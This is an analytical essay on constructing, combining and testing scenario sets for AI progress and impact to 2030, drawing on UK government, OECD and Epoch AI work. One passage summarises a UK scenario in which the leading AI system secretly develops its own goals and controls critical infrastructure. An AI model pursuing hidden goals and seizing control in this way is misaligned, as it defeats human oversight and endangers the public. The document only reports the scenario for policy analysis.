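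If every factor has two levels, five scenarios can cover every pair of levels from different factors for at most four factors. Each level must appear at least twice, because it has to appear with both levels of every other factor. So each factor has a rarer level that appears in two scenarios and a more common one that appears in three. The rarer levels of any two factors must share exactly one scenario, because they have to appear together, but if they shared both scenarios, neither would appear with the other factor's more common level. Among five scenarios, at most four pairs can overlap this way, for example 1 and 2, 1 and 3, 1 and 4, and 1 and 5, so a fifth factor requires a sixth scenario.

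Six scenarios are then enough for up to ten factors, if every pair is possible. Each factor has two levels, high and low. Every factor is high in scenario 1 and in exactly two of the other five scenarios, with a different two for each factor.

The number of scenarios needed climbs quickly as factors gain levels. Two factors with five levels each have 25 pairs of levels between them, and one scenario can show only one of those pairs, so covering them all takes at least 25 scenarios. For six such factors, 25 are also enough. If the levels are numbered 0 to 4 and the first two factors have levels *x* and *y*, the other four can take the remainders of *x* + *y*, *x* + 2*y*, *x* + 3*y* and *x* + 4*y* after division by 5. The 25 choices of *x* and *y* then produce every pair of levels for every two factors. For example, *x* = 3 and *y* = 4 give the scenario 3, 4, 2, 1, 0, 4.

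Covering every pair of levels doesn't cover every set of three. Three two-level factors have eight joint settings, so six or seven scenarios can't show them all. An outcome that needs three things to happen together could still be missing.

### The British scenarios of 2023

The British government has published two sets of AI scenarios and scored every scenario on every factor, so these ideas can be tested on them. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) presents a set that officials made hurriedly in 2023 for that year's AI Safety Summit. They consulted more than 70 experts and merged 27 narrower uncertainties into five broad ones. Each of these became an axis with two extreme outcomes, which gives 2⁵ = 32 combinations.

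The officials compared every outcome with every other and eliminated combinations that seemed particularly implausible or incoherent. That left 13. Experts voted on the 13 to help find five that were diverse and interesting enough. The scores below run from 1 (low) to 5 (high):

| Scenario | Capability | Safety | Access | Use | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
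| AI "Wild West" | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | 4 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | 5 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | 5 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 2 |

One scenario combines the highest capability with poor safety and another combines it with fairly strong safety, so a department could test a plan against both. But no scenario scores above 3 for global cooperation, so the set fails even the weaker test of including both ends of every axis.

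If 1 and 2 count as low and 4 and 5 as high, the five axes have 40 possible pairs of extremes, and the set contains 24 of them. Eight of the 16 missing pairs involve high cooperation. Another combines low capability with poor safety, as in a future where AI systems have hardly improved but people misuse them widely. Officials may have judged some of the missing pairs implausible when they cut the 32 combinations to 13, but they could not have included all 40 pairs because five scenarios are too few to cover every pair on five axes.

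The Government Office for Science also left out largely benign futures, because most of the experts thought that governments would have to act to bring one about, and the scenarios assume no new action by the UK government. This makes sense for testing policies, since a plan that works only when everything goes well is of little use. But the set doesn't show how well things could go.

### The update of June 2026

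The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) replaces the earlier set. It makes labour displacement a separate axis, so that a scenario can have widespread use of AI without widespread job losses. The six axes each run from 1 to 5, which gives 5⁶ = 15,625 possible sets of scores. There are again five scenarios:

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
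|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

This set is clearly better than the old one in one respect, because it includes both ends of every axis. Augmented Growth, a scenario the office added to balance risks with opportunities, accounts for much of this improvement. In it, allies agree on shared safety standards, AI systems mostly behave as intended, and people keep their jobs while output grows quickly.

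However, no scenario now combines the highest capability with strong security. The highest capability occurs only in Take-Off, where the leading system has secretly developed its own goals and controls critical infrastructure. Take-Off replaced Knife's Edge, which scored 4 for safety. The office says it lowered the score to 1 to better reflect the scenario's themes and to absorb Unpredictable Advanced AI, which already scored 1. This makes the scenario more coherent, since Knife's Edge was partly about a system that nobody could fully evaluate. But merging the two left no future in which AI systems outperform experts at nearly everything and still do what people want.

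That gap matters for policy because, if such systems were secure, firms would probably trust them with more work, and governments might face mass unemployment without any rogue AI. An employment department would want to test its plans against that future, but the closest scenario is Transformation Economy, where AI systems only match an average person on most cognitive tasks.

Since capability scores 5 in just one scenario, it can meet only one level of each other axis, so most pairs that include the highest capability are missing. The set also lacks a scenario with both wide access and high adoption. The office itself does not rule out the missing pairs below:

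| Missing pair | The office's own view |
|---|---|
| Highest capability, strong security | Security measures typically lag behind capability |
| Highest capability, low adoption | Possible if access is restricted, or if law, organizations or culture get in the way |
| Highest capability, strong cooperation | Very capable systems could start an arms race, but could also mobilise cooperation |
| Wide access, high adoption | Capable open models that anyone can use would likely broaden adoption |

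The last row is the oddest because the office considers the connection likely, yet no scenario shows it. In Open Frontier, access scores 5 but adoption scores only 3, partly because security problems deter organizations.

By the same count of extremes as before, the 2026 set contains 34 of 60 pairs. (It would contain 37 if Slow Burn's access score were 2, as an annex gives it, instead of 3.) On the full five-point scale, the set contains 75 of 375 pairs of levels, or one in five, which is the most any five scenarios could contain.

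So the choice of these five wasn't careless. Five scenarios can't cover many more pairs across six axes, though a sixth could have shown systems that are both highly capable and secure. The office could also publish a list of the missing pairs, marking those it considers impossible. A department could then test its plans against each of the others in a line or two, without a full scenario.

With so few scenarios, the office's general findings can depend on which ones it chose to write. The office declines to estimate how likely the scenarios are, but it states that commercial and security pressures drive rapid and extensive adoption "in most futures". Adoption scores 4 or 5 in three of the five scenarios, and adding two with slow adoption would have reversed that majority.

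### Letting a model find the scenarios

All the rules so far choose single combinations. An analyst who has a computer model that calculates outcomes can also use scenario discovery, which looks for a whole region of futures by searching for the conditions under which a plan performs poorly. Eker and Kwakkel cite Bryant and Lempert (2010), among others, for this method.

Suppose the ministry from earlier decided against the retraining scheme and now wants to know under what conditions it would regret that. Its analysts have a model that estimates the share of office work done by AI systems from capability growth, the speed of adoption, running costs and a dozen other inputs. They draw 1,000 combinations of inputs at random from the ranges they consider possible, run the model on each, and mark the 200 runs in which the share exceeds half.

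The analysts then look for a "box", which is a set of limits on a few inputs that leaves all the others free. One common algorithm starts with a box containing every run. It tries trimming a thin slice from each end of each input's range, keeps whichever trim most increases the share of marked runs inside the box, and repeats. With made-up numbers, the search might go like this:

| Box | Runs inside | Marked runs inside | Coverage | Density |
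|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 1,000 | 200 | 100% | 20% |
| Fast capability growth | 300 | 170 | 85% | 57% |
| Fast capability growth and quick adoption | 150 | 120 | 60% | 80% |

Coverage is the share of all marked runs that fall inside the box, which is 120 ÷ 200 = 60 per cent for the smallest box. Density is the share of runs inside the box that are marked, which is 120 ÷ 150 = 80 per cent. Shrinking a box usually raises density and lowers coverage, so the analysts have to compromise between the two. Each extra limit also makes the box harder to explain.

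The resulting scenario is simple enough for a minister to remember. Not having the scheme becomes a problem if capability grows fast and firms adopt it quickly, almost regardless of what else happens. The search chose these two inputs by their effect on the outcome, whereas people using the two-axis method choose them in advance. The box also describes a group of futures, so it makes sense to ask how likely it is.

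The model runs can't be used to answer that question, because the analysts spread them evenly over the possible values. If 200 of the 1,000 runs are marked, that doesn't mean the chance of trouble is 20 per cent. Similarly, unless the combinations inside the box are equally likely, a density of 80 per cent doesn't mean that trouble is 80 per cent likely once both conditions hold.

The 80 marked runs outside the box also matter, because they may have a different cause, such as moderate progress with a collapse in running costs. The analysts can remove the 150 runs they have already explained and search the other 850 for a second box. If they can't find one, the remaining marked runs are too scattered for any short description to cover.

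### Robust decision making

Scenario discovery is normally one step in robust decision making, a process that developed from testing policies instead of predicting outcomes. Eker and Kwakkel describe a version for problems with several competing goals. The analyst first lists the uncertainties, the available actions, the relationships between them, and the measures of success. A program searches for promising plans, and the analyst tests each plan on many model runs, regardless of how likely those runs are. Scenario discovery then shows where the plans fail, so that people can improve them and test them again.

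Whether a plan counts as robust depends on the measure. One measure is the largest regret, which is the most a plan falls short of the best plan for any single future. Another divides a plan's average result by the spread of its results, which favours plans that do well on average and vary little across futures. A plan can score well on one and poorly on the other, so Eker and Kwakkel calculate both for each goal.

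A weakness of the usual version is that the program searches for plans that work well in a single reference future. Watson and Kasprzyk (2017) had it search in several futures taken from the boxes where a plan failed. Eker and Kwakkel object that picking exact values from a box is subjective, that it yields only severe cases, and that different plans fail under different conditions. For example, a retraining scheme and a tax on AI would have different boxes, so neither box can represent the future of AI in general.

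They propose keeping only the runs in which every outcome falls in the worse half of its range, and choosing the most diverse few by the formula above. They tested this on a standard exercise in which a town decides how much pollution to release into a lake each year. The plans they found were more robust and offered a wider variety of trade-offs than plans designed for the reference future alone. This is encouraging, but the lake is hypothetical and its model is simple. The rule also deliberately discards the better half of every outcome's range, so it does not suit an analyst who wants the full range of outcomes.

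### When the model is wrong

Coverage and density measure how well a box describes the model's results, so both can be high even when the model is wrong. In the first office-work example, fast growth and wide adoption together raised AI's share of the work from 10 to 60 per cent, because each makes the other more effective. A model that added their separate effects, of 10 and 15 points, would give only 35 per cent. If the ministry used that model, none of these futures would pass the 50 per cent mark, and the analysts would have nothing to search for and might report that the ministry can safely do without the scheme.

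A model that makes the opposite mistake, exaggerating how strongly the factors reinforce each other, will raise false alarms by marking too many runs. The search may then find a box around a danger that doesn't exist. Leaving out an input, such as liability law, is harder to notice because a missing input can't appear in a box. Running the model a million times instead of a thousand would make its results more precise but wouldn't correct either mistake.

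The analysts can treat the structure of the model as one more uncertain factor. They might run the additive and reinforcing versions on the same 1,000 combinations and search each set of results separately. If both searches find a similar box, that box doesn't depend on how the two effects combine. If only one search finds it, the ministry's decision depends on whether fast progress and wide adoption reinforce each other. The ministry can then look for evidence on that, for example by comparing firms that adopted early AI systems with firms that waited for better ones.

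## Turning a scenario set into a range for AI capability or impact

An analyst can often find the envelope of an outcome quantity by calculating its value for just two well-chosen combinations, rather than for all of them. But this range may be no better than one found by extending a trend line, and it may be too narrow or too wide for reasons the calculation doesn't reveal.

### When two combinations are enough

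The shortcut works if raising a factor always moves the outcome in the same direction, whatever the levels of the other factors. The outcome is then highest when every factor is at the end of its range that raises the outcome, and lowest when every factor is at the opposite end. These are called corner combinations because, if two factors are drawn as the sides of a rectangle, the two combinations are at opposite corners.

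In the 48-combination table, suppose that AI systems do more office work when capability grows faster, adoption is wider, open models are closer to closed ones, safeguards hold, and there is no compute limit. The top corner has all five features and the bottom corner has none, and the analyst needs to estimate only these two combinations instead of all 48.

This may not work if combinations have been deleted. The group in that example rejected a narrow gap with working safeguards, which removed the top corner. Two of the remaining combinations could now be the highest, one with a narrow gap and failing safeguards and the other with a wide gap and working safeguards. Both have accelerating capability, wide adoption and no compute limit. No other remaining combination can exceed the higher of these two, so the group needs three estimates, one for each of them and one for the bottom corner.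 A fourth estimate, for the deleted corner, would show how much the top of the range depends on that rejection.

Factors can reinforce each other without breaking the rule. In the first office-work table, fast growth added more under wide adoption than under limited adoption, but it raised the value in both cases, so the corners still gave the lowest and highest values.

The rule breaks when a factor changes direction. Suppose that fast growth adds office work if safeguards hold, but causes such serious accidents if they fail that banks and ministries switch the systems off. With illustrative numbers:

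| | Safeguards hold | Safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Slow capability growth | 20% | 15% |
| Fast capability growth | 60% | 5% |

An analyst who assumes that slow growth always means less office work would report a range of 15 to 60 per cent and miss the outcome of 5 per cent. Checking every corner would find it, but the number of corners doubles with each factor, so 14 factors have 16,384. That is too many for a workshop to assess, though a computer can check them all if there is a formula for the outcome.

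Even checking every combination of the factors' lowest and highest values can miss the highest outcome, which may occur at values in between. For example, firms need nobody to check AI systems' work if the systems can't do any, and hardly anybody if the systems never make mistakes. They need the most checkers somewhere between those extremes.

Whether higher AI capability increases or reduces job losses may depend on adoption. The Government Office for Science notes that there might be less labour displacement if higher capability came with lower adoption.

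### What feedback does to the upper end

In a corner calculation, the analyst sets the value of every factor. But if better AI systems speed up AI research, a growth rate that the analyst held constant will rise, because the outcome changes one of its own inputs.

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), shows how much a little feedback matters. It measures capability partly by the length of software task, in human working time, that AI systems complete with an 80 per cent success rate. This length had been doubling about every seven months. In the paper's fastest scenario, each doubling takes 10 per cent less time than the one before, so the doublings take 7 months, then 6.3, then 5.7, and so on. The total time for any number of doublings never exceeds 7 ÷ 0.1 = 70 months, so the rule, taken literally, gives infinitely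 long tasks in under six years.

Hobbs and colleagues stop extrapolating at tasks of one month and don't consider task length a useful measure beyond that. They call the 10 per cent figure "relatively arbitrary". If each doubling were 30 per cent faster than the last, their fastest scenario would arrive in 2027. At 3 per cent it could arrive in 2034, and with no acceleration it could arrive in 2037.

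Choosing a more cautious percentage only delays the date when such a formula produces implausibly large values. To set the upper end of the range, the analyst needs a reason for the growth to stop, such as a shortage of electricity.

Feedback can also make a range too wide. If fast progress leads governments to pass strict rules that slow it down, the scenario with the fastest progress in every year may never occur.

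### Four years of compute and efficiency

Growth in training compute and algorithmic efficiency accounts for much of the progress in AI. Training compute is the number of calculations developers use to train a model. Algorithmic efficiency measures how little compute they need to reach a given performance, so if it triples, they need a third as much. Multiplying the two growth rates gives the growth in effective compute.

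Suppose that training compute grows between 2.5 and 5 times a year and efficiency between 3 and 6 times. Effective compute always rises with both, so two corners are enough:

- at the lowest rates, it grows 2.5 × 3 = 7.5 times a year, or 7.5⁴ ≈ 3,200 times in four years;
- at the highest rates, it grows 5 × 6 = 30 times a year, or 30⁴ = 810,000 times in four years.

The top of the range is 256 times the bottom. Each of the two rates is uncertain by a factor of two, so their product is uncertain by a factor of four, and compounding over four years raises that to 4⁴.

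An analyst can narrow this range by assigning probabilities to the rates. Suppose each rate stays constant for the four years and is equally likely to fall anywhere in its range on a logarithmic scale, where going from 2.5 to 3 counts as much as going from 3 to 3.6. If the rates are independent, they will rarely both be near the same end of their ranges, so the middle 90 per cent of outcomes runs from about 7,600 to 337,000, a factor of 44. If the rates are perfectly correlated, it runs from about 4,200 to 614,000, a factor of 147.

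The assumption of constant rates matters even more. If both rates took new, independent values every year, high and low values would partly cancel out, and the middle 90 per cent would span a factor of only about 6. A forecaster who draws new random rates for each year of a simulation may get a narrow range for this reason alone.

Splitting a forecast into more factors also widens the envelope. With five independent factors, each as uncertain as these two, the envelope would span a factor of about a million, although the middle 90 per cent of outcomes would span a factor of only about 370. The ends of the envelope describe futures in which every factor pushes the outcome in the same direction, so an envelope without probabilities becomes less informative as factors are added.

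### Where estimates of the two rates stand

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the compute behind the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year, which is the top of the range in the example. The bottom is close to the growth in chip supply. *AI scaling*, a running list of findings from the research institute Epoch AI, reports that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024.

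Training runs can outgrow the chip supply only by taking a larger share of it or lasting longer. If runs grew fivefold a year and supply 2.5-fold, then without longer runs the largest run's share would double each year, a 16-fold rise in four years. A run that started with more than about 6 per cent of the world's AI computing power would then need more than all of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent in 2025, by Epoch AI's count, so they have some room to expand, but four more years at the top rate of fivefold growth would be difficult.

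Readers should also check which years a growth figure covers. The summary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives 125-fold growth in training compute by 2030, while the main text gives about 3,000-fold. Both figures fit fivefold annual growth, over three years (5³ = 125) and five years (5⁵ = 3,125). The main text seems to count two more years, which multiplies the result by 25.

Efficiency is much harder to measure than compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a 2024 estimate that efficiency improves two- to sixfold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the results of 179 models on 38 tests into one capability scale, then estimates how much improvement remains after accounting for compute. Its central estimate is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, but the range runs from 1 to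 50. Including only the models with the best algorithms gives an estimate of ninefold, with a range of 3 to 40.

Much of this uncertainty comes from separating the effect of compute from that of better methods. To do this, Ho and colleagues needed families of models that differed in size but were otherwise built in the same way. They had enough data for only three, all versions of Meta's Llama, and one implied much faster efficiency growth than the other two.

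The example's range of 3 to 6 therefore implies more certainty than anyone has. With a range of 1 to 50 instead, effective compute would grow by a factor of between 39 and 3.9 billion in four years, so the high end would be 100 million times the low end. No choice of scenarios will narrow that gap by much, because the uncertainty is about the past as well as the future.

The two rates probably aren't independent either. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares an earlier estimate of a 22,000-fold efficiency gain over ten years with the gain that the same decade's new methods would bring to small training runs. At 10¹⁶ operations, that gain could be as little as 20-fold, or about 1.35 times a year instead of 2.7. If the best methods help mainly in large runs, slow growth in compute also means slow growth in efficiency, which favours the wider 90 per cent range. Hobbs and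 colleagues note that researchers disagree about this, and cite one analysis according to which limits on compute would have little effect on algorithmic progress.

### Limits from outside the scenarios

Physical and financial limits can cut off the top of a range without anyone having to judge which stories are plausible. Epoch AI's *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published in August 2024, estimates the largest training run that each of four resources would allow by 2030. The other limits in this table concern money and the economy:

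| Limit | Estimate | What it bounds |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power, across US data centres | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ operations | an input (training compute) |
| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ operations | an input (training compute) |
| Training data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² operations | an input (training compute) |
| Delays within and between chips | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² operations | an input (training compute) |
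| Money | depends on investors | an input (training compute) |
| Work that AI cannot do | depends on its share of all work | impact |
| Time needed for adoption | often several years | impact |

A training run needs all four physical resources, so the scarcest one limits its size. Power has the smallest low estimate and the smallest high estimate of the four, which gives a range of 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ operations. Epoch AI itself concludes that runs of about 2 × 10²⁹ operations are likely to be possible, roughly 10,000 times the compute of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023.

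Whether this narrows the earlier example depends on which figure the analyst believes. Suppose the largest run at the start of the four years uses 10²⁷ operations. A limit of 2 × 10²⁹ allows training compute to grow 200-fold instead of 625-fold, so the top of the range for effective compute falls from 810,000 to 200 × 6⁴ = 259,200. With a limit of 2 × 10³⁰, the top stays at 810,000.

The power estimate itself depends on several assumptions that could turn out differently. Epoch AI calculated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would use 5,000 times the compute of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 27 megawatts. At the same efficiency and training time, the run would need 135 gigawatts. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient, simpler arithmetic to double that efficiency, and runs to last three times as long. Together these changes would reduce the power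 needed 24-fold, to about 6 gigawatts.

On the supply side, Epoch AI expected US data centres to have about 90 gigawatts by 2030, with other uses taking 60 and leaving 30 for AI. A modest error in the total would therefore greatly change the amount left for AI. If total capacity grew by 10 per cent a year instead of the assumed 15, there would be about 71 gigawatts, leaving only 11 for AI.

Construction time is a firmer limit over a few years. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* puts the typical construction time for a very large data centre at one to three years, and for one of Meta's at four to five. An analyst writing in late 2026 can therefore partly bound the compute available in 2030 by counting the sites that companies have already planned or begun.

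Money is the least fixed of these limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the compute cost of the largest training runs at about $500 million, and Hobbs and colleagues cite past cost growth of 2.8 times a year. At that rate, a run would cost about $31 billion after four more years. Whether anyone pays for it depends on what the previous models earned, so this limit is part of a feedback loop. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $433 million in 2023 to nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A budget limit based on what seemed affordable in 2023 would have been far too low.

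### Why limits on inputs need not limit capability

None of the limits in the table bounds capability directly, because developers who can't get more compute can still find better methods, run models for longer on each question, or train small models on the answers of large ones.

Ho and colleagues estimate that better algorithms alone would add about 0.3 points a year on their capability scale if training compute stopped growing, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5. Four years at 0.3 would add 1.2 points, more than the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4o (1.77) and GPT-5 (2.65). The gain would be smaller if new methods pay off only in larger training runs, but even the low estimate of 0.1 points a year leaves some progress.

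An analyst can convert a range for effective compute into one for capability, but this adds uncertainty. In the model that Ho and colleagues use, capability rises by about 0.168 points times the natural logarithm of the factor by which effective compute grows. The 256-fold spread in the example therefore corresponds to 0.168 × ln 256 = 0.93 points of capability. They found that one extra point goes with tasks about 40 times as long, so 0.93 points corresponds to a factor of 31 in task length. But the value of 0.168 differs among the three Llama families, and the factor of 31 becomes about 12 with the lowest value and about 60 with the highest.

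### Limits on impact

Economic growth models include a different bottleneck that arises when tasks depend on one another. Suppose that producing something takes 100 hours of work and AI systems do 60 of those hours of work at no cost. If the people they replace move to the remaining tasks, output can rise to at most 100 ÷ 40 = 2.5 times its old level, however good the AI systems become at their tasks.

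This limit bounds impact, not capability, and it depends heavily on the share of work that AI systems can't do. If they take over 90 of the 100 hours, output can rise tenfold, and if they take over all 100, the limit disappears. The limit also weakens if customers can switch to products that need less human work. So an analyst shouldn't treat it as fixed across scenarios with different levels of capability.

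The same arithmetic applies to AI research. If AI systems write all the code but researchers still have to wait for experiments, the waiting limits how much research can speed up. This bottleneck bounds efficiency growth, which is an input. It may eventually weaken too, if AI systems find ways to learn from fewer experiments.

Slow adoption can make the range for impact in a given year narrower than the range for capability. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that AI systems that match doctors' diagnoses in research often need three to five more years for approval, training and integration before hospitals use them widely. A system that first reaches that standard in 2028 would then have little effect on most patients by 2030. But software developers widely adopted coding assistants within one to four years, so a single delay would not fit the whole economy.

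### How wide the published ranges are

Hobbs and colleagues describe four scenarios for 2030 and supplement them with rules for how task length might grow. Starting from GPT-5, which handled 26-minute software tasks with an 80 per cent success rate in August 2025, their rules give roughly these results for mid-2030:

| Scenario | What happens to the seven-month doubling time | Task length |
|---|---|---|
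| Progress stalls | growth stops after one more doubling | 52 minutes |
| Progress slows | lengthens by 30% with each doubling | about 11 hours |
| Progress continues | stays the same | about 135 hours |
| Progress accelerates | shortens by 10% with each doubling | more than a month |

The top of the range is more than 800 times the bottom, and it could be higher still because the extrapolation stops at a month. The bottom seems too low. The Government Office for Science cites a figure of 12 hours from METR, an organization that measures task length, for February 2026, the month the paper came out. That figure is for a 50 per cent success rate, at which GPT-5 managed 217 minutes. One more doubling would have given only about seven hours.

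The paper's plausible range is as broad in words as in numbers, running from a plateau near the 2025 level to systems that broadly surpass people, with superintelligence as a variant. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities and say their scenarios don't cover every plausible course. The experts they consulted mostly expected progress to slow or continue, but considered a wide range of scenarios plausible.

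The *International AI Safety Report 2026* presents the same four scenarios, which its writers worked on with the OECD. The same range in both documents is therefore only one piece of evidence.

The British range starts higher, because even the lowest capability score in the Government Office for Science's 2026 scenarios describes systems substantially more capable than today's. None of the scenarios has AI progress stalling. At the top of the range, AI systems outperform experts at nearly all cognitive tasks. The office warns that the ends of its scales are "not absolute minima or maxima", so a forecaster shouldn't read them as limits.

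The Forecasting Research Institute's three scenarios cover a similar span, but its experts attached probabilities to them. That makes them more useful to a forecaster than a wider range without probabilities. Forecasters disagree about how likely fast progress is. In a pilot study cited by the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI forecasting experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that AI would advance as much in two years as it would in six at the recent pace, while superforecasters, who are generalists with good forecasting records, gave 8 per cent.

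The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* does not cover a comparable range, because it follows one course of events, in which AI systems automate AI research, to two alternative endings. It would fit within Hobbs and colleagues' superintelligence variant, near the top of their range.

### What a scenario set adds to a trend line

A forecaster could ignore all these scenarios and extrapolate from past progress. Ho and colleagues found that the best models had gained about 0.55 points a year on their scale, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.45 to 0.67. Extending this trend to October 2028 puts the best models at tasks that take a person 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

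One argument for stopping there is that the numbers in scenario sets often come from trends anyway. The four task lengths above all start from the same model and doubling time, and differ only in an adjustment that somebody chose. If the adjustments are arbitrary, the set adds little to the statement that progress may be faster or slower than before.

A trend line also reflects whatever dependence there has been between compute, efficiency and investment, so the forecaster doesn't have to guess it. Splitting the trend into parts requires that guess, and in the earlier example it didn't narrow the range. The envelope for compute and efficiency over four years spanned a factor of 31 in task length, while the interval around the direct trend, extended to four years, spans a factor of about 26. The direct forecast also comes with a probability, so people can score it later and update it whenever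 a new model appears.

Scenarios are useful because that interval covers only uncertainty about the slope of the line, assuming that the line continues. Ho and colleagues point out that their forecast doesn't account for the causes of the trend, and their data contain a possible break in April 2024. Progress averaged 0.35 points a year before then and 0.69 after. Over three years, the difference between those rates amounts to a factor of about 42 in task length, while the published interval spans a factor of only about 12. So the choice of which trend to extend matters more than the uncertainty in its slope.

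Scenarios help a forecaster work through the reasons for choosing one trend over another. Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* forecasts that current trends in AI's inputs will continue, but lists the most credible causes of a departure from them: a change in investors' mood, tight regulation, shortages of chips or energy, and the automation of AI research. Each could be a factor in a scenario table. A forecaster who has thought about them knows what to watch for and which way to revise the forecast if one occurs.

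Scenarios have a bigger advantage over extrapolation for forecasting AI's impact than for forecasting its capability. There is no long record of unemployment caused by advanced AI to extrapolate from, as there is for training compute. Forecasters have to make assumptions about adoption, law and how firms reorganize work, and it is better to state those assumptions than to hide them in a trend line fitted to a few years of data.

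For capability over the next two or three years, the trend is a better starting point than the scenarios, which are most useful for testing the trend's interval. A 95 per cent interval normally leaves a 2.5 per cent chance of an outcome below its lower end. An interval for October 2028 that starts at 2.6 weeks is therefore inconsistent with a 10 per cent chance that progress stalls and AI systems are limited to tasks of a day or less. A forecaster who holds both has to lower that probability or widen the interval.

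Combining the two methods makes sense for estimating impact in 2030. In the office-work example, the analyst could take the levels of capability growth from the trend and its possible breaks, then estimate how much work AI systems would do at each level under limited and wide adoption. The range would still depend on judgements about adoption, but its capability part would rest on measurements the analyst can update.

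## Comparing scenario sets with what happened

An old scenario set usually contains one future that resembles what happened and several that don't, so it is easy to praise or ridicule. Anyone assessing whether its range was good has to decide how to test it before looking at the results.

### A test to write down in advance

The tester first fixes the outcome quantities and dates, because that choice can determine the result. For example, RCP8.5 is the highest of four emissions pathways that climate researchers have used since about 2011. Pedersen, van Vuuren and colleagues, in *Variability in historical emissions trends suggests a need for a wide range*, compared it with actual carbon dioxide emissions. The growth rate of emissions has matched a much lower pathway, but total emissions from 2005 to 2020 were close to RCP8.5. Both comparisons are accurate, but pathways that start from the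 same level take many years to build up different totals, so total emissions barely distinguish them yet.

The quantity also has to be measurable when the date arrives. The Centre for Future Generations expressed part of its AI projections as scores on RE-Bench, the test of AI research tasks. The Centre expects AI systems to exhaust the test before they reach a score of about 1.7. After that, the scores couldn't distinguish fast progress from very fast progress.

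Next, the tester reads off the lowest and highest value for each date, using the edition that came out before the period began, and counts how many outcomes fell inside. Suppose the publishers said that their ranges would hold 90 per cent of outcomes, but only five out of ten fell inside. If the outcomes are independent, the chance of so poor a result is

P(5 or fewer) = sum over *k* from 0 to 5 of C(10, *k*) × 0.9^*k* × 0.1^(10 − *k*) ≈ 0.0016

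where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* outcomes from ten. That is about 0.2 per cent, so the publishers were almost certainly overconfident. Seven out of ten would be much weaker evidence, since a result that poor or worse has a 7 per cent chance even if the claim of 90 per cent is right.

Outcomes in AI are seldom independent, since one surprise about investment can push training compute, task length and revenue out of their ranges together. In an extreme case, the ten outcomes form two independent groups of five, and all five outcomes in a group fall inside or outside their ranges together. If each group has a 90 per cent chance of falling inside, the chance that at least one group misses, leaving five or fewer outcomes inside, is 1 − 0.9² = 19 per cent. The result that seemed to be strong evidence against the ranges would therefore not be unusual.

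Most publishers of scenarios don't say how often their ranges should contain the real outcome, but random draws give a rough benchmark. If *k* scenarios were drawn at random from the correct distribution and ranked together with the real outcome, the outcome would be equally likely to take any of the *k* + 1 places. It would fall outside the scenarios' range if it came first or last, so the chance of a miss would be 2 ÷ (*k* + 1), or one in three for five scenarios. Writers who deliberately look for extremes should miss less often.

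The last step is to penalise width, because a range from zero to infinity never misses. Statisticians use a formula called the interval score, in which lower is better. For a range meant to hold 90 per cent of outcomes, it adds the width of the range to 20 times the distance by which the outcome missed it. (The 20 is 2 ÷ 0.1, where 0.1 is the permitted share of misses.) If AI systems turn out to do 65 per cent of office work in 2030, three ranges score like this:

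| Range | Width | Penalty for missing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 to 60% | 50 | 20 × 5 = 100 | 150 |
| 0 to 100% | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 40 to 70% | 30 | 0 | 30 |

For quantities that multiply every year, such as training compute, it makes sense to take logarithms first. The tester should also score a simple trend line by the same rule. If the trend line does better, the scenarios didn't improve the range, though they may have been useful for other things.

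### Thirty years of emissions scenarios

Climate researchers have produced four generations of emissions scenarios since 1990, an unusually long record to test. *An assessment of the performance of scenarios against historical global emissions* (Pedersen, Santos and colleagues, 2020) compared all four with actual emissions from fossil fuels and industry up to 2018. Those emissions had grown by 1.7 per cent a year since 1990. They stayed inside the ranges of the 1992 scenarios, the SRES scenarios of 2000 and the baselines from the 2010s, but rose above the range of the 1990 scenarios after 2000.

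That miss was small. Emissions grew by 1.8 per cent a year from 1985 to 2020, compared with 1.7 per cent in the highest 1990 scenario. But the range had an obvious weakness. Its highest scenario assumed no climate policy, and the other three had lower emissions, so if there was no climate policy and growth was even slightly faster than expected, emissions were bound to exceed the range.

The three successes are less impressive than they sound. They aren't independent, because all three sets were compared with the same history of emissions. The 1992 set had six scenarios, and by the benchmark above, the range of six random draws from the correct distribution would contain the outcome about 70 per cent of the time. Rob Swart and Detlef van Vuuren, who co-wrote the paper, had helped make some of the scenarios they were judging.

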